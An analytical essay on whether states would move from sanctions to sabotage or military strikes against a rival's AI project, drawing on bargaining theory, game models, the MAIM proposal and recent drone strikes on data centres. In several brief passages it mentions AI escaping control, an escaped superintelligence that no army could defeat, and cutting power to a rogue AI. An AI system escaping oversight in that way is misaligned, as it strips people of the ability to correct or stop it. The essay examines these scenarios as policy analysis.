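# Will high stakes in AI push enforcement from sanctions to sabotage or force?

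## The dispute and the tools of enforcement

Enforcement in international politics is action by one or more states to stop or prevent another state from doing something they have forbidden or fear. Governments have tried for decades to enforce limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, often with economic sanctions, at times with sabotage, and occasionally with bombs. Strategists now ask which of these means governments would use against an AI project. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. A commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) described American proposals ranging from a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to pre-emptive military action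 against anyone who tried to build it.

Suppose that intelligence services in several countries conclude that one state is six months from completing a superintelligence. Its data centres are built, the chips are installed, and diplomatic protests have had no effect. Other governments could impose sanctions, covertly sabotage the project, or bomb it. Some strategists expect leaders who think the stakes are high enough to move beyond sanctions quickly. Others expect economic pressure to remain the main tool, especially where both sides have nuclear weapons.

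### What each tool does

Sanctions punish a state's conduct with economic penalties, such as trade, financial or travel bans. They leave the data centres running until the government decides that its losses outweigh what it hopes to gain from the project, which can take years and may never happen. A failure and a success both appear in the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite the UN sanctions that followed. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, and the UN lifted most of its sanctions on the country. Sanctions carry less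 risk of war than the harsher tools, which is a large part of their appeal, but in the six-month case they look hopeless unless they are severe and immediate. A threat of sanctions made years earlier might have kept the leaders from starting the project.

Export controls limit the sale of particular goods, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. They can work without changing the target's mind, because they limit what it can build. They do nothing about chips a state already has, so imposing them when a rival is six months from finishing is too late. They do make those chips harder to replace if they are later destroyed. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that Yandex's supercomputers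 there ran on US-designed Nvidia chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. Economic pressure added to the effect of force in this case, because the shortage of chips made the drone strikes more damaging.

Sabotage is deliberate disruption by covert or cyber means, short of open military attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) places it on an escalation ladder, a list of responses ordered from mild to severe: espionage, covert interference with a rival's project, cyberattacks that the victim can see, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities. Covert sabotage can work fast once an intruder has access, though getting access may take a long time. It is also deniable, because the outcome of training an AI model is hard to predict even when nobody interferes. But a government that does not know it has been sabotaged learns nothing about what its rivals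 will tolerate, and the saboteur may not know whether the damage was enough. Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI, add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that workable methods of sabotage could run out as each side strengthens its defences.

A military strike can do its damage within hours. Data centres are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and they are expensive to rebuild. But a strike on one site cannot destroy data that is also stored elsewhere. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, Amazon could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, but most customers recovered using backups or copies in other regions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. A trained AI model is a set of files, and a state that expects to be bombed will keep copies of it. A strike therefore mostly delays the target by destroying chips, and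 the length of the delay depends on how quickly the target can get more. A strike also kills people, and it is the tool most likely to bring retaliation, up to nuclear war if the target has nuclear weapons.

Strategists and lawyers sort such attacks by timing. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes its enemy is about to strike; Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the usual example. A preventive attack addresses a more distant danger. The Royal Australian Air Force defines a preventive strike as military action to keep an adversary from acquiring the ability to attack, and Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor fits that description. International law allows some pre-emption as self-defence, but on the traditional reading it allows almost no prevention, because the test is how soon the enemy's attack would come, regardless of how severe it would be.

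Bombing a data centre six months before its product is ready is prevention by this standard. The MIRI draft, however, calls such action pre-emption and justifies it under the UN Charter's right of self-defence, on the ground that the threat is so large and so fast. That amounts to treating the system's completion as the attack. Governments that reject this reasoning would regard the raid as aggression.

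### The escalation claim, link by link

The prediction that the six-month case ends in sabotage or force is a chain of premises:

1. Leaders believe that the AI system will decide who holds power, or whether anyone survives.
2. They judge sanctions too weak to change the rival's mind, or too slow to change it in time.
3. They think a harsher tool would probably stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
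4. They judge the risks of that tool, war included, to be smaller than the danger of letting the project finish.
5. They go ahead and use it.

Leaders can accept everything above the last link and still hold back, because their allies object or because they hope another threatened state will act instead.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept nearly all of the claim that high stakes in AI will push enforcement from sanctions to sabotage or force. They expect that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, that states will act to disable a threatening project, and that treaties not backed by a threat of force will fail. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. But they think physical attacks on data centres will probably be unnecessary because quieter means are available. A reader can therefore believe that high stakes lead to sabotage without believing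 that they lead to air strikes.

Premise 2 depends largely on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", fully automated AI research in which AI systems build their successors. If it made research only ten times faster, they calculate, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. At that pace, sanctions that took two years to work would take effect after the equivalent of twenty years of progress.

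All five links have to hold, so moderate confidence in each justifies rather little confidence in the whole. If, for illustration, each has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. These figures cover only deliberate escalation along this route. A war that began over something else, or a misread cyber intrusion, could lead to the same attack.

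The premises also affect one another, and not all in the same direction. A leader who believes the stakes are decisive will accept more risk, which supports premise 4. But the rival's leaders may believe the same about the same machine. If so, they will endure more economic pain before giving it up, which weakens sanctions, and they will retaliate harder against anyone who tries to destroy it, which makes force more dangerous. Which effect is larger depends heavily on what the target can do in return.

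### The claim that economic pressure stays the main tool

Those who expect economic pressure to remain the main tool can dispute different steps in the argument that high stakes lead to force, starting with the premise that AI threatens national survival. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten American survival, because US nuclear forces still deter an attack and the coming decades will have several centres of power anyway. A state that feels secure has little reason to bomb another country's data centres. Doubts about the value of AGI also weaken the case for force. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power, which could prove unworkable.

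One can also accept that the stakes are enormous and reject premise 4. A nuclear power that strikes another's data centre risks one catastrophe to avert another, and the danger of war is easier to foresee than the effects of an unfinished AI system. A government cannot undo a raid on the wrong building, but it can apply economic pressure years earlier, when intelligence about the project is still poor, and tighten or relax that pressure as the evidence changes.

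Barnett and Scher, who are very alarmed about superintelligence, share some of these doubts. They question whether world leaders would carry out aggressive sabotage, since destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from present US-China relations and past sabotage has typically taken place in wartime. But their own list of precedents weakens the second point, because it includes cyber operations against the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, neither of which took place during an open war.

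The sceptics have the easier case against deliberate escalation, because breaking one link is enough to block it. But they also claim that enforcement will stay with sanctions, and governments might instead give up on stopping the rival altogether. Frelinger and Mueller, writing for the research organisation RAND, propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient and prepares to counter AI-enabled military threats without trying to restrict the pace of progress. If governments chose that course, they would use neither force nor sanctions to stop the rival.

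### Enforcing a rule and acting alone

Much depends on whether other states have agreed to forbid the project or only fear it. An agreement provides a rule, someone to judge breaches, and a shared understanding of what happens after a breach. Under the MIRI draft treaty, which no government has adopted, a suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council normally come before any sabotage, seizure of chips or military action. The parties also promise not to retaliate against measures that meet the treaty's conditions.

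However, the draft waives that order in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A project six months from superintelligence would almost certainly qualify, so the sanctions-first rule would apply only to less urgent cases. The draft also applies to states that never signed it, which have promised nothing and have not given up their right to retaliate.

Where no agreement exists, each government relies on its own intelligence and sets its own red lines, meaning thresholds that bring a response when a state crosses them. Barnett and Scher give a condition for such a standoff to hold. The others must be able to detect and answer a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Splitting the answer into a decision and its effect gives:

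*time to detect + time to decide + time for the tool to work < breakout time*

If breakout takes six months, and governments need two months to be sure it is happening and another to agree on a response, the tool they choose must work in less than three months. A strike can work that quickly, and so can sabotage if the access is already in place, but sanctions probably cannot. Governments can also lengthen the breakout time. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centres and chip plants, as states scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Export controls work slowly, but they could also help lengthen it if governments applied them early.

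### Fear of a rival and fear of the machine

The governments in the six-month case might fear either of two outcomes. In one, the rival keeps control of its system and gains a decisive advantage, a lead that would let it dominate all others however they respond. In the other, nobody controls the system, and the state that built it suffers along with everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues count both as threats to survival, and Barnett and Scher agree that either could motivate sabotage.

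The two fears still call for different remedies. A state that fears domination can try to catch up or bargain for a share of the technology, and it will want to continue its own project in the meantime. Catching up does not help a state that fears loss of control, which also has to worry about its own laboratories and those of its allies. But it has an argument that might persuade the target's leaders, because their lives are also at risk. If it bombs a rival's data centre in the name of human safety while still running its own, few will believe that safety was the motive.

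Fear of losing control also pushes enforcement earlier. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on American defence planning, the speaker warned that no army could defeat an escaped superintelligence and no treaty could bind it. If that is right, punishment after an escape is useless and all enforcement has to come beforehand. A settlement over dominance would not remove the danger either. Barnett and Scher observe that the United States and China could credibly renounce a decisive advantage over each other and still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

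### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence tests every step of the argument from high stakes to sabotage or force. Formal theory can show that force follows from certain assumptions about power, time and information, but not whether real leaders hold those assumptions. Most of the assumptions come from strategic arguments by people who usually have a policy to recommend. Treaty drafts and policy plans show what their drafters think enforcement would require, which is different from what a government would do when the time came.

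The history of weapons programmes has the advantage that leaders made those choices with lives at stake. But there are few cases, none concerns AI, and threats that worked quietly are easy to miss. Games put people under some of the same pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face an acute security crisis and work through its implications with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. This can expose considerations that an analyst at a desk would overlook, but the players are reacting to an invented scenario and don't have to live with the consequences. Survey experiments can vary the stakes at random and measure how support for force responds, but most respondents will never have to make the decision.

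The most direct evidence is how governments have behaved, and as of early December 2026 no state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to halt it. Data centres have been attacked, however. Ukraine struck the Yandex sites in retaliation for Russian strikes on its own data centres. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Martin expects the damage to set back Russian AI but to have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia is far behind the leaders. Landymore reports in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (2026) that the sites Iran hit in March were not AI data centres. Cook reports in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) that at the end of November Iran's security chief threatened to hit AI sites in the region if Washington ordered new strikes, and warned that the result would be an economic crisis.

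All of these attacks and threats came during wars that did not begin over AI. The public record is fairly reliable on air strikes, which are hard to hide, but much less reliable on sabotage, because outsiders could mistake a successful covert operation for a training run that went wrong.

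## Formal theory: when a state would choose force over sanctions

Political scientists who model war mathematically start by asking why states fight at all. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to war. If one state has an 80 percent chance of winning a dispute by force, the two could agree to an 80-20 split and avoid the destruction. Similarly, for a state watching a rival build a powerful AI system, force is the best choice only if no settlement, with or without economic pressure behind it, would leave it as well off.

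The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is private information. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponents do and has reasons to exaggerate or hide them. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because that might have spoiled the plan. A government with an unexpectedly strong AI system would have the same difficulty if proving its strength meant showing a rival how the system worked.

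### The commitment problem

Fearon's other reason, which theorists call a commitment problem, applies even when nobody has any secrets. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely offer a permanent deal today, but no court will enforce it, and in a few years the state will be able to demand more. Its rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not expect an invasion. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans, whether or not it attacked their countries. A government could likewise bomb a data centre because it expected that the AI's owner would otherwise dictate terms from then on, even if it did not believe the owner would invade.

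In Fearon's model two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, without end. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war decides the matter for good. The rising state's chance of winning is *p₁* now and a higher *p₂* from the next period on. War costs the declining state *c*, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with the present one. The declining state attacks at once if

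*δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²*

Roughly, the state attacks if the power it expects to lose is large relative to the cost of war. When leaders care a great deal about the future, *δ* is close to 1 and the right-hand side is tiny, so a small expected loss of power is enough for the state to attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, made war more expensive. In his version fighting destroys a share *d* of all the benefits, whoever wins, so it stays costly however far ahead the leaders look. He also let the declining state make the offers. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by *Δ*, a sufficiently patient declining state fights when

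*Δ(1 − d) > d*

Suppose that a state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today and will have a 70 percent chance once its AI system is finished, and that war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. If its rival fights now, the rival can expect 70 percent of what survives, which is 56 percent of the original benefits. If the rival waits, it will have to concede 56 percent to avoid a war and will keep only 44 percent, so it fights now. A permanent split of 65 to 35 in the rival's favour would be better than war for both of them, but the rising state would break the agreement as soon as the system was running.

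If war would instead destroy 40 percent of the benefits, the declining state expects 42 percent from fighting and 58 percent from waiting, so it waits. In Powell's version, no shift of power is large enough to justify a war that destroys at least half of the benefits, as a nuclear war presumably would.

That result depends on who sets the terms after power has shifted, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that in the same example next year counts for nine-tenths as much as this year. If the declining state makes the offers, it will fight only when war would destroy less than about 25 percent of the benefits. If the stronger rival makes the demands, as in Fearon's model, the declining state will fight even when war would destroy about 75 percent. If the finished AI let its owner win without suffering any damage, the declining state could expect to keep nothing by waiting.

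Fearon describes two ways to avoid preventive war. First, the declining state would have no reason to attack now if it could commit itself to fight later rather than give in. Nuclear forces that could survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, known as a secure second strike, might come close to such a commitment if leaders expect them to survive the rival's AI as well. Second, the rising state can give up some of its new strength, as European powers that gained territory sometimes did by letting others make compensating gains. The state leading in AI might limit its own computing power or share the technology, though other states would need to be able to verify this.

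The speed of the power shift also matters. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. In ordinary economic growth the yearly shift is small, so the rising state can usually offer its rival enough to make waiting worthwhile. Fully automated AI research might cause a large shift within a few months.

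Powell also found that war can occur without a shift of power. If deterring an enemy costs a great deal every year, a state may decide that one war is cheaper than guarding against the enemy forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. A government tired of an endless AI race could reason the same way, although the United States paid for deterrence and did not attack.

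*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two reasons to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state completes it. The application is fair, but Fearon himself did not think that the preventive motive alone produced the war in 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so he thought the motive had made them more willing to risk a war.

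### What a rival cannot see

Both models assume that everyone knows how fast power is shifting, and they treat the shift as something that happens to states, as economic growth might. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because a government that expects investing to bring a preventive war does not invest. If the investment can stay hidden, a government may be tempted to finish it in secret and reveal it only once it is complete. Its rivals know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

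Rivals can see only part of an AI project, because a large data centre is hard to hide but a better training method does not show up in satellite images. Inspections that showed rivals both the chips and how they were used would move the situation towards the peaceful case, but only if the threat of a strike were believable. If the target has nuclear weapons and nobody expects a strike, it can go ahead even though rivals can see what it is doing.

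More information can also make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. The British did not know at first how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions while they found out. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that he wanted more than they would ever concede, and more willing to fight. Transparency helps most when it comes early enough for a government to change its plans. Proof that a rival has almost finished a superintelligence and will not stop could make war more likely.

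Uncertainty about the future can restrain governments too. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the assumption that states can foresee shifts of power and has them estimate future strength from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but fewer than earlier models predicted. This result differs from Debs and Monteiro's because the state is unsure about something different. A government that suspects a secret programme may fear a surprise, while one that can see the programme but doubts how much power it will bring has a reason to wait. AI produces both kinds of doubt. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, and sees no obvious threshold at which to attack.

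### Sanctions that slow the shift

In the models discussed so far, a state either settles or fights. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe 2017) adds sanctions as an option and shows that they can avert a preventive war by making a shift in power more gradual. These sanctions limit a rival's military strength and don't have to change its mind, so they are more like export controls on chips than travel bans.

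Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the rising state's chance of winning will go from 30 to 70 percent, that war destroys a fifth of the benefits, and that next year counts for nine-tenths as much as this one. If the whole shift comes within a year, the declining state loses at least 1.6 years' worth of all the benefits in dispute by waiting. The rising state could hand over everything for that year and still not make up the loss. If sanctions spread the shift evenly over ten years, the declining state loses about 0.85 years' worth by waiting the first year, and less in later years. The rising state can hand over that much, so there is a deal that both states can keep. If sanctions spread the shift over only two years, the declining state still attacks.

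Sanctions can fail by being too harsh as well as too weak. *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of McCormack and Pascoe's work, explains that the target of very severe sanctions may arm faster, or attack before the sanctions take effect. Moderate sanctions sharply reduced the probability of war. According to the summary, this result assumes that sanctions hurt both economies and shift military power towards the state that imposes them. Export controls on chips would violate the second assumption if the target responded by building a chip industry that eventually served it better than imports had.

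The paper includes a case on American sanctions against Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran had depended on Western weapons and had to make do with poor replacement parts. Peace Science Digest reports that by the end of the war, Iran had 12 working helicopters out of 500 and 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war. But Iran was wearing out its equipment in battle, and a country at peace with a stock of working chips would feel a shortage much more slowly.

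McCormack and Pascoe also argue that sanctions should be judged against what would have happened without them. Sanctions may have worked even if the rival grew stronger, because otherwise it might have grown stronger faster, or the sanctioning state might have gone to war. A rival's progress under chip controls is thus poor evidence that the controls failed. The argument is sound, but officials can also use it to defend almost any sanctions, since nobody can observe whether a war was avoided. To support that defense, they would need some independent estimate of how fast the rival would have advanced without sanctions.

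### Choosing between sanctions, sabotage and a strike

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the three tools compare. Let *V* be how much a government would lose if the rival's project succeeded. Let *s* be a tool's chance of stopping the project, and let *C* be how much the government would lose by using the tool, in the same units as *V*. The tool is then worth *sV − C*. Suppose sanctions have a 20 percent chance of success and a *C* of 1, sabotage has a 50 percent chance and a *C* of 10, and a military strike has a 70 percent chance and a *C* of 100.

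| Tool | *s* | *C* | Worth if *V* = 20 | Worth if *V* = 100 | Worth if *V* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 19 | 199 |
| Sabotage | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 490 |
| Strike | 0.7 | 100 | −86 | −30 | 600 |

Sabotage becomes better than sanctions once the stake exceeds 30, and a strike becomes better than sabotage once it exceeds 450. As the stake grows, the downsides of each option matter less, and the government chooses whichever is most likely to work.

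But the thresholds depend heavily on circumstances. If the rival is still years from finishing, sanctions have more time to work. If that raises their chance of success to 45 percent, sabotage becomes the better choice only when the stake exceeds 180, six times the earlier figure. The same leaders, with the same fears, might therefore choose sanctions in one year and sabotage a few years later.

The risk of nuclear war has a larger effect. Suppose a strike has a chance *r* of starting a war with losses equal to the stake. The strike is then worth 0.7*V* − 100 − *rV*. With a 10 percent risk, it beats sabotage only if the stake is above 900, and with a 15 percent risk, only if the stake is above 1,800. At 20 percent or more, no stake is high enough. The strike is only 20 percentage points more likely to succeed than sabotage, so a larger stake raises the expected loss from war at least as much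 as the expected gain from that higher chance of success.

Uncertain intelligence strengthens this effect. If there is an even chance that the dangerous project exists, the expected benefits of sabotage and of a strike both fall by half, but the risk of war does not. A 10 percent risk of war is then enough to rule out a strike, however high the stakes. But if the risk of war is close to zero, high enough stakes can justify a strike on very weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro describe this danger, and it is greatest for targets that cannot retaliate.

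The choice therefore depends on more than the stakes. It also depends heavily on how much more likely the harsher tool is to succeed and whether its worst outcome grows with the stake, and it depends on whether sabotage is available. With a 20 percent risk of nuclear war, the strike never beats sabotage, but it beats the original, weaker sanctions once the stake exceeds 330. If stronger defences made sabotage useless, a government that had planned to go no further than sabotage might therefore bomb instead. The example also favours sabotage, because it leaves out the chance that a cyberattack starts a war.

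### Root's games between the United States and China

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Root finds that cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, since neither side would gain by changing its choice alone.

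The following payoffs are not Root's. They are a standard set of numbers with the same structure, with the American payoff first in each pair:

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States sabotages** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from restraint. China faces the same payoffs. Each state does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 if they had held back.

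The result depends heavily on the payoff of 5 for sabotaging alone. Suppose that a lone saboteur gets only 2, because the victim retaliates or trade collapses. Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual restraint, and each side will hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* classifies the use of nuclear weapons as a stag hunt, because each side can safely retaliate but neither can safely strike first. The claim that mutual sabotage is the natural outcome therefore requires some reason to believe that a lone saboteur would do better than it would under mutual restraint.

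Root's next game adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that come with a breakthrough in AGI. In the illustrative table, they would raise the reward for getting ahead alone, say from 5 to 20. A single round would end as before, because both sides would already choose sabotage. The change matters more in a repeated game, where each side can threaten to stop cooperating for good if the other cheats. With a reward of 5, that threat sustains cooperation if both sides value the next round at least half as much as the present one. With a reward of 20, they must value it at least about nine-tenths as much.

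Root nevertheless counts repetition among the factors that make competition worse, although the textbook result is that repeated play can support cooperation. Fearon's account of two gunslingers suggests one way this could happen. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live near each other, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal, because the victim would be dead. If the first state to reach AGI can permanently dominate the other, the threat of future punishment fails for the same reason, but it still works if the lead lasts only a year or two.

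The possibility of pre-emptive strikes adds to the instability in Root's models. According to Fearon, this possibility rules out every stable settlement only if the advantage of attacking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose a state wins 70 percent of the time when it attacks first and 40 percent when it is attacked first, an advantage of 0.3. If everything in dispute is worth 1, peace is unstable when the two sides' costs add up to less than 0.3. Between nuclear powers, they would probably add up to far more. Fearon also doubted that leaders reason this way in practice, since even the leaders of 1914, who had extreme ideas about the value of striking first, had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and so makes other disputes more dangerous.

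Finally, Root considers dangers that both countries share: misuse, proliferation, and AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. These could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Suppose cooperation in the table includes agreed limits on dangerous AI, and both sides lose the same amount whenever at least one refuses to cooperate. With the original payoffs, a loss greater than 2 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. Higher stakes then make restraint easier, because the confidence each side needs that the other will cooperate falls from just over 50 percent with a loss of 3 to just over 10 percent with a loss of 11. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* similarly models two states that either race to superintelligence or pause. It allows the costs of winning the race to exceed the benefits, and works out how high those costs must be before a moratorium serves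 both states' interests.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* reaches a much more pessimistic result. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a state is less willing to strike first when war would be more destructive, because waiting keeps it alive. In its model of the AGI race, the expected harm from a disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. The state believes that its rival will deploy anyway, so holding back would not make a catastrophe any less likely, and coming second would mean complete domination. The table gives the same result for a state that is certain the other will not cooperate, because it suffers the shared loss whatever it does, so the size of that loss does not affect its choice.

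In these models, the same fear of catastrophe can therefore encourage restraint or have no effect, depending on what each side expects of the other. The content of the agreement matters just as much. If cooperation only meant that both countries left each other's laboratories alone, the shared danger would remain even when they cooperated, and a state that feared losing control of AI would have more reason to sabotage its rival.

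## The strategic case that states will sabotage rival AI projects

The models in the previous section show when sabotage or force would be worthwhile, given certain beliefs about AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that governments will come to hold such beliefs and act on them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Critics at several research organisations have attacked their thesis of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and Hendrycks has replied.

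### Why a rival's project looks like a threat

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think the main danger of one state alone having a superintelligence is that it could invent and field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. They put little weight on any particular weapon, but think the state might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. An American pledge to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This is Fearon's commitment problem with a very large shift of power.

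A state that started an intelligence recursion might also be unable to control the resulting AI, which could endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja think even the state's allies would be alarmed.

A foreign government therefore has reason to fear the project whether or not its builders are competent, because success could lead to domination and failure could produce a machine that nobody controls. But the project might succeed and bring only a modest lead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote in 2025, and that it could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If they are wrong, a foreign government has much less reason to fear domination, but it still has reason to fear a loss of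 control.

### Why AI projects look easy to disrupt

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotaging rival AI projects is feasible, at least for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could defend themselves better, but the effort would slow them down in a race.

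Data centres may be harder to shut down than this suggests. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could halt an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. It reports that on-site backup power kept data centres running on two recent occasions when the grid connection failed. The paper is about a government acting on its own territory, but a foreign saboteur would face the same backup power.

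Lasting disruption is harder still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect sabotage to slow AI progress for a while but not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one cluster of computers and may eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that runs from espionage to wider hostilities. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), says the ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends the ladder to the assassination of researchers and to nuclear strikes, but thinks steps become much less likely as they grow more severe.

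### Prediction and advice

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and will do it if they must. They also recommend organising these threats as a system of deterrence, and readers have had trouble telling the prediction from the advice. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, proponents of MAIM first say that they expect it to become the "default regime" and then discuss what the United States must make clear to its rivals for it to work. Wildeford and Delaney criticise this mixing of prediction and advice. A defender of MAIM, commenting under their essay, agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

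Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage anyway, but they recommend a more predictable form of it because the default is disorganised attacks. Under their proposal, governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, agree on an escalation ladder, and open their data centres to inspection. They would also avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. The original paper recommends building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

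A reader can accept the prediction and reject the advice, or the reverse, because the advice depends on judgements that don't help much in predicting what China will do. Delaney compares three futures: MAIM leads to a nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States builds superintelligence alone. Which of these risks is worth running depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make AI safe without extra time, and how one values a future that America shares with China compared with one that America dominates.

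The prediction is also hard to test by counting attacks, because perfect deterrence would produce none. A better test would be whether rivals try to interfere when a state openly begins an intelligence recursion. If they could interfere and did not try, that would count heavily against MAIM.

### Where economic pressure fits

The ladder does not include sanctions on a major power, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not base their case for sabotage on sanctions having been tried and found too weak. They recommend economic measures mostly for other purposes. They want states to control who gets advanced chips, to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors such as terrorists, and to strengthen their own economies with AI.

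The critics disagree about how to classify economic tools. In an endnote, Delaney describes sanctions and export controls as pressure not directly related to AI. Limits on chip sales do act on AI directly, though a travel ban does not. Abecassis treats export controls as the one measure against a rival's AI progress that states already use, and asks why threats of sabotage have not followed. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about blocking chip supplies suggests that export controls could serve the same purpose as sabotage, more slowly and with less danger.

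Sanctions fit MAIM less well because they work by punishment, while the lower steps of MAIM work by denial. Abecassis uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will regret succeeding. But his example of deterrence is the American effort to prevent a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which includes the threat of severe economic consequences as well as possible military intervention. The US government evidently thinks economic punishment can help to deter a nuclear power even when a great deal is at stake. The case for MAIM gives reasons to expect sabotage, but few to expect governments to drop economic pressure in favour of it.

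### What rivals can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can watch each other well enough to stop a dangerous project in time. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing programme and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms or data efficiency. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

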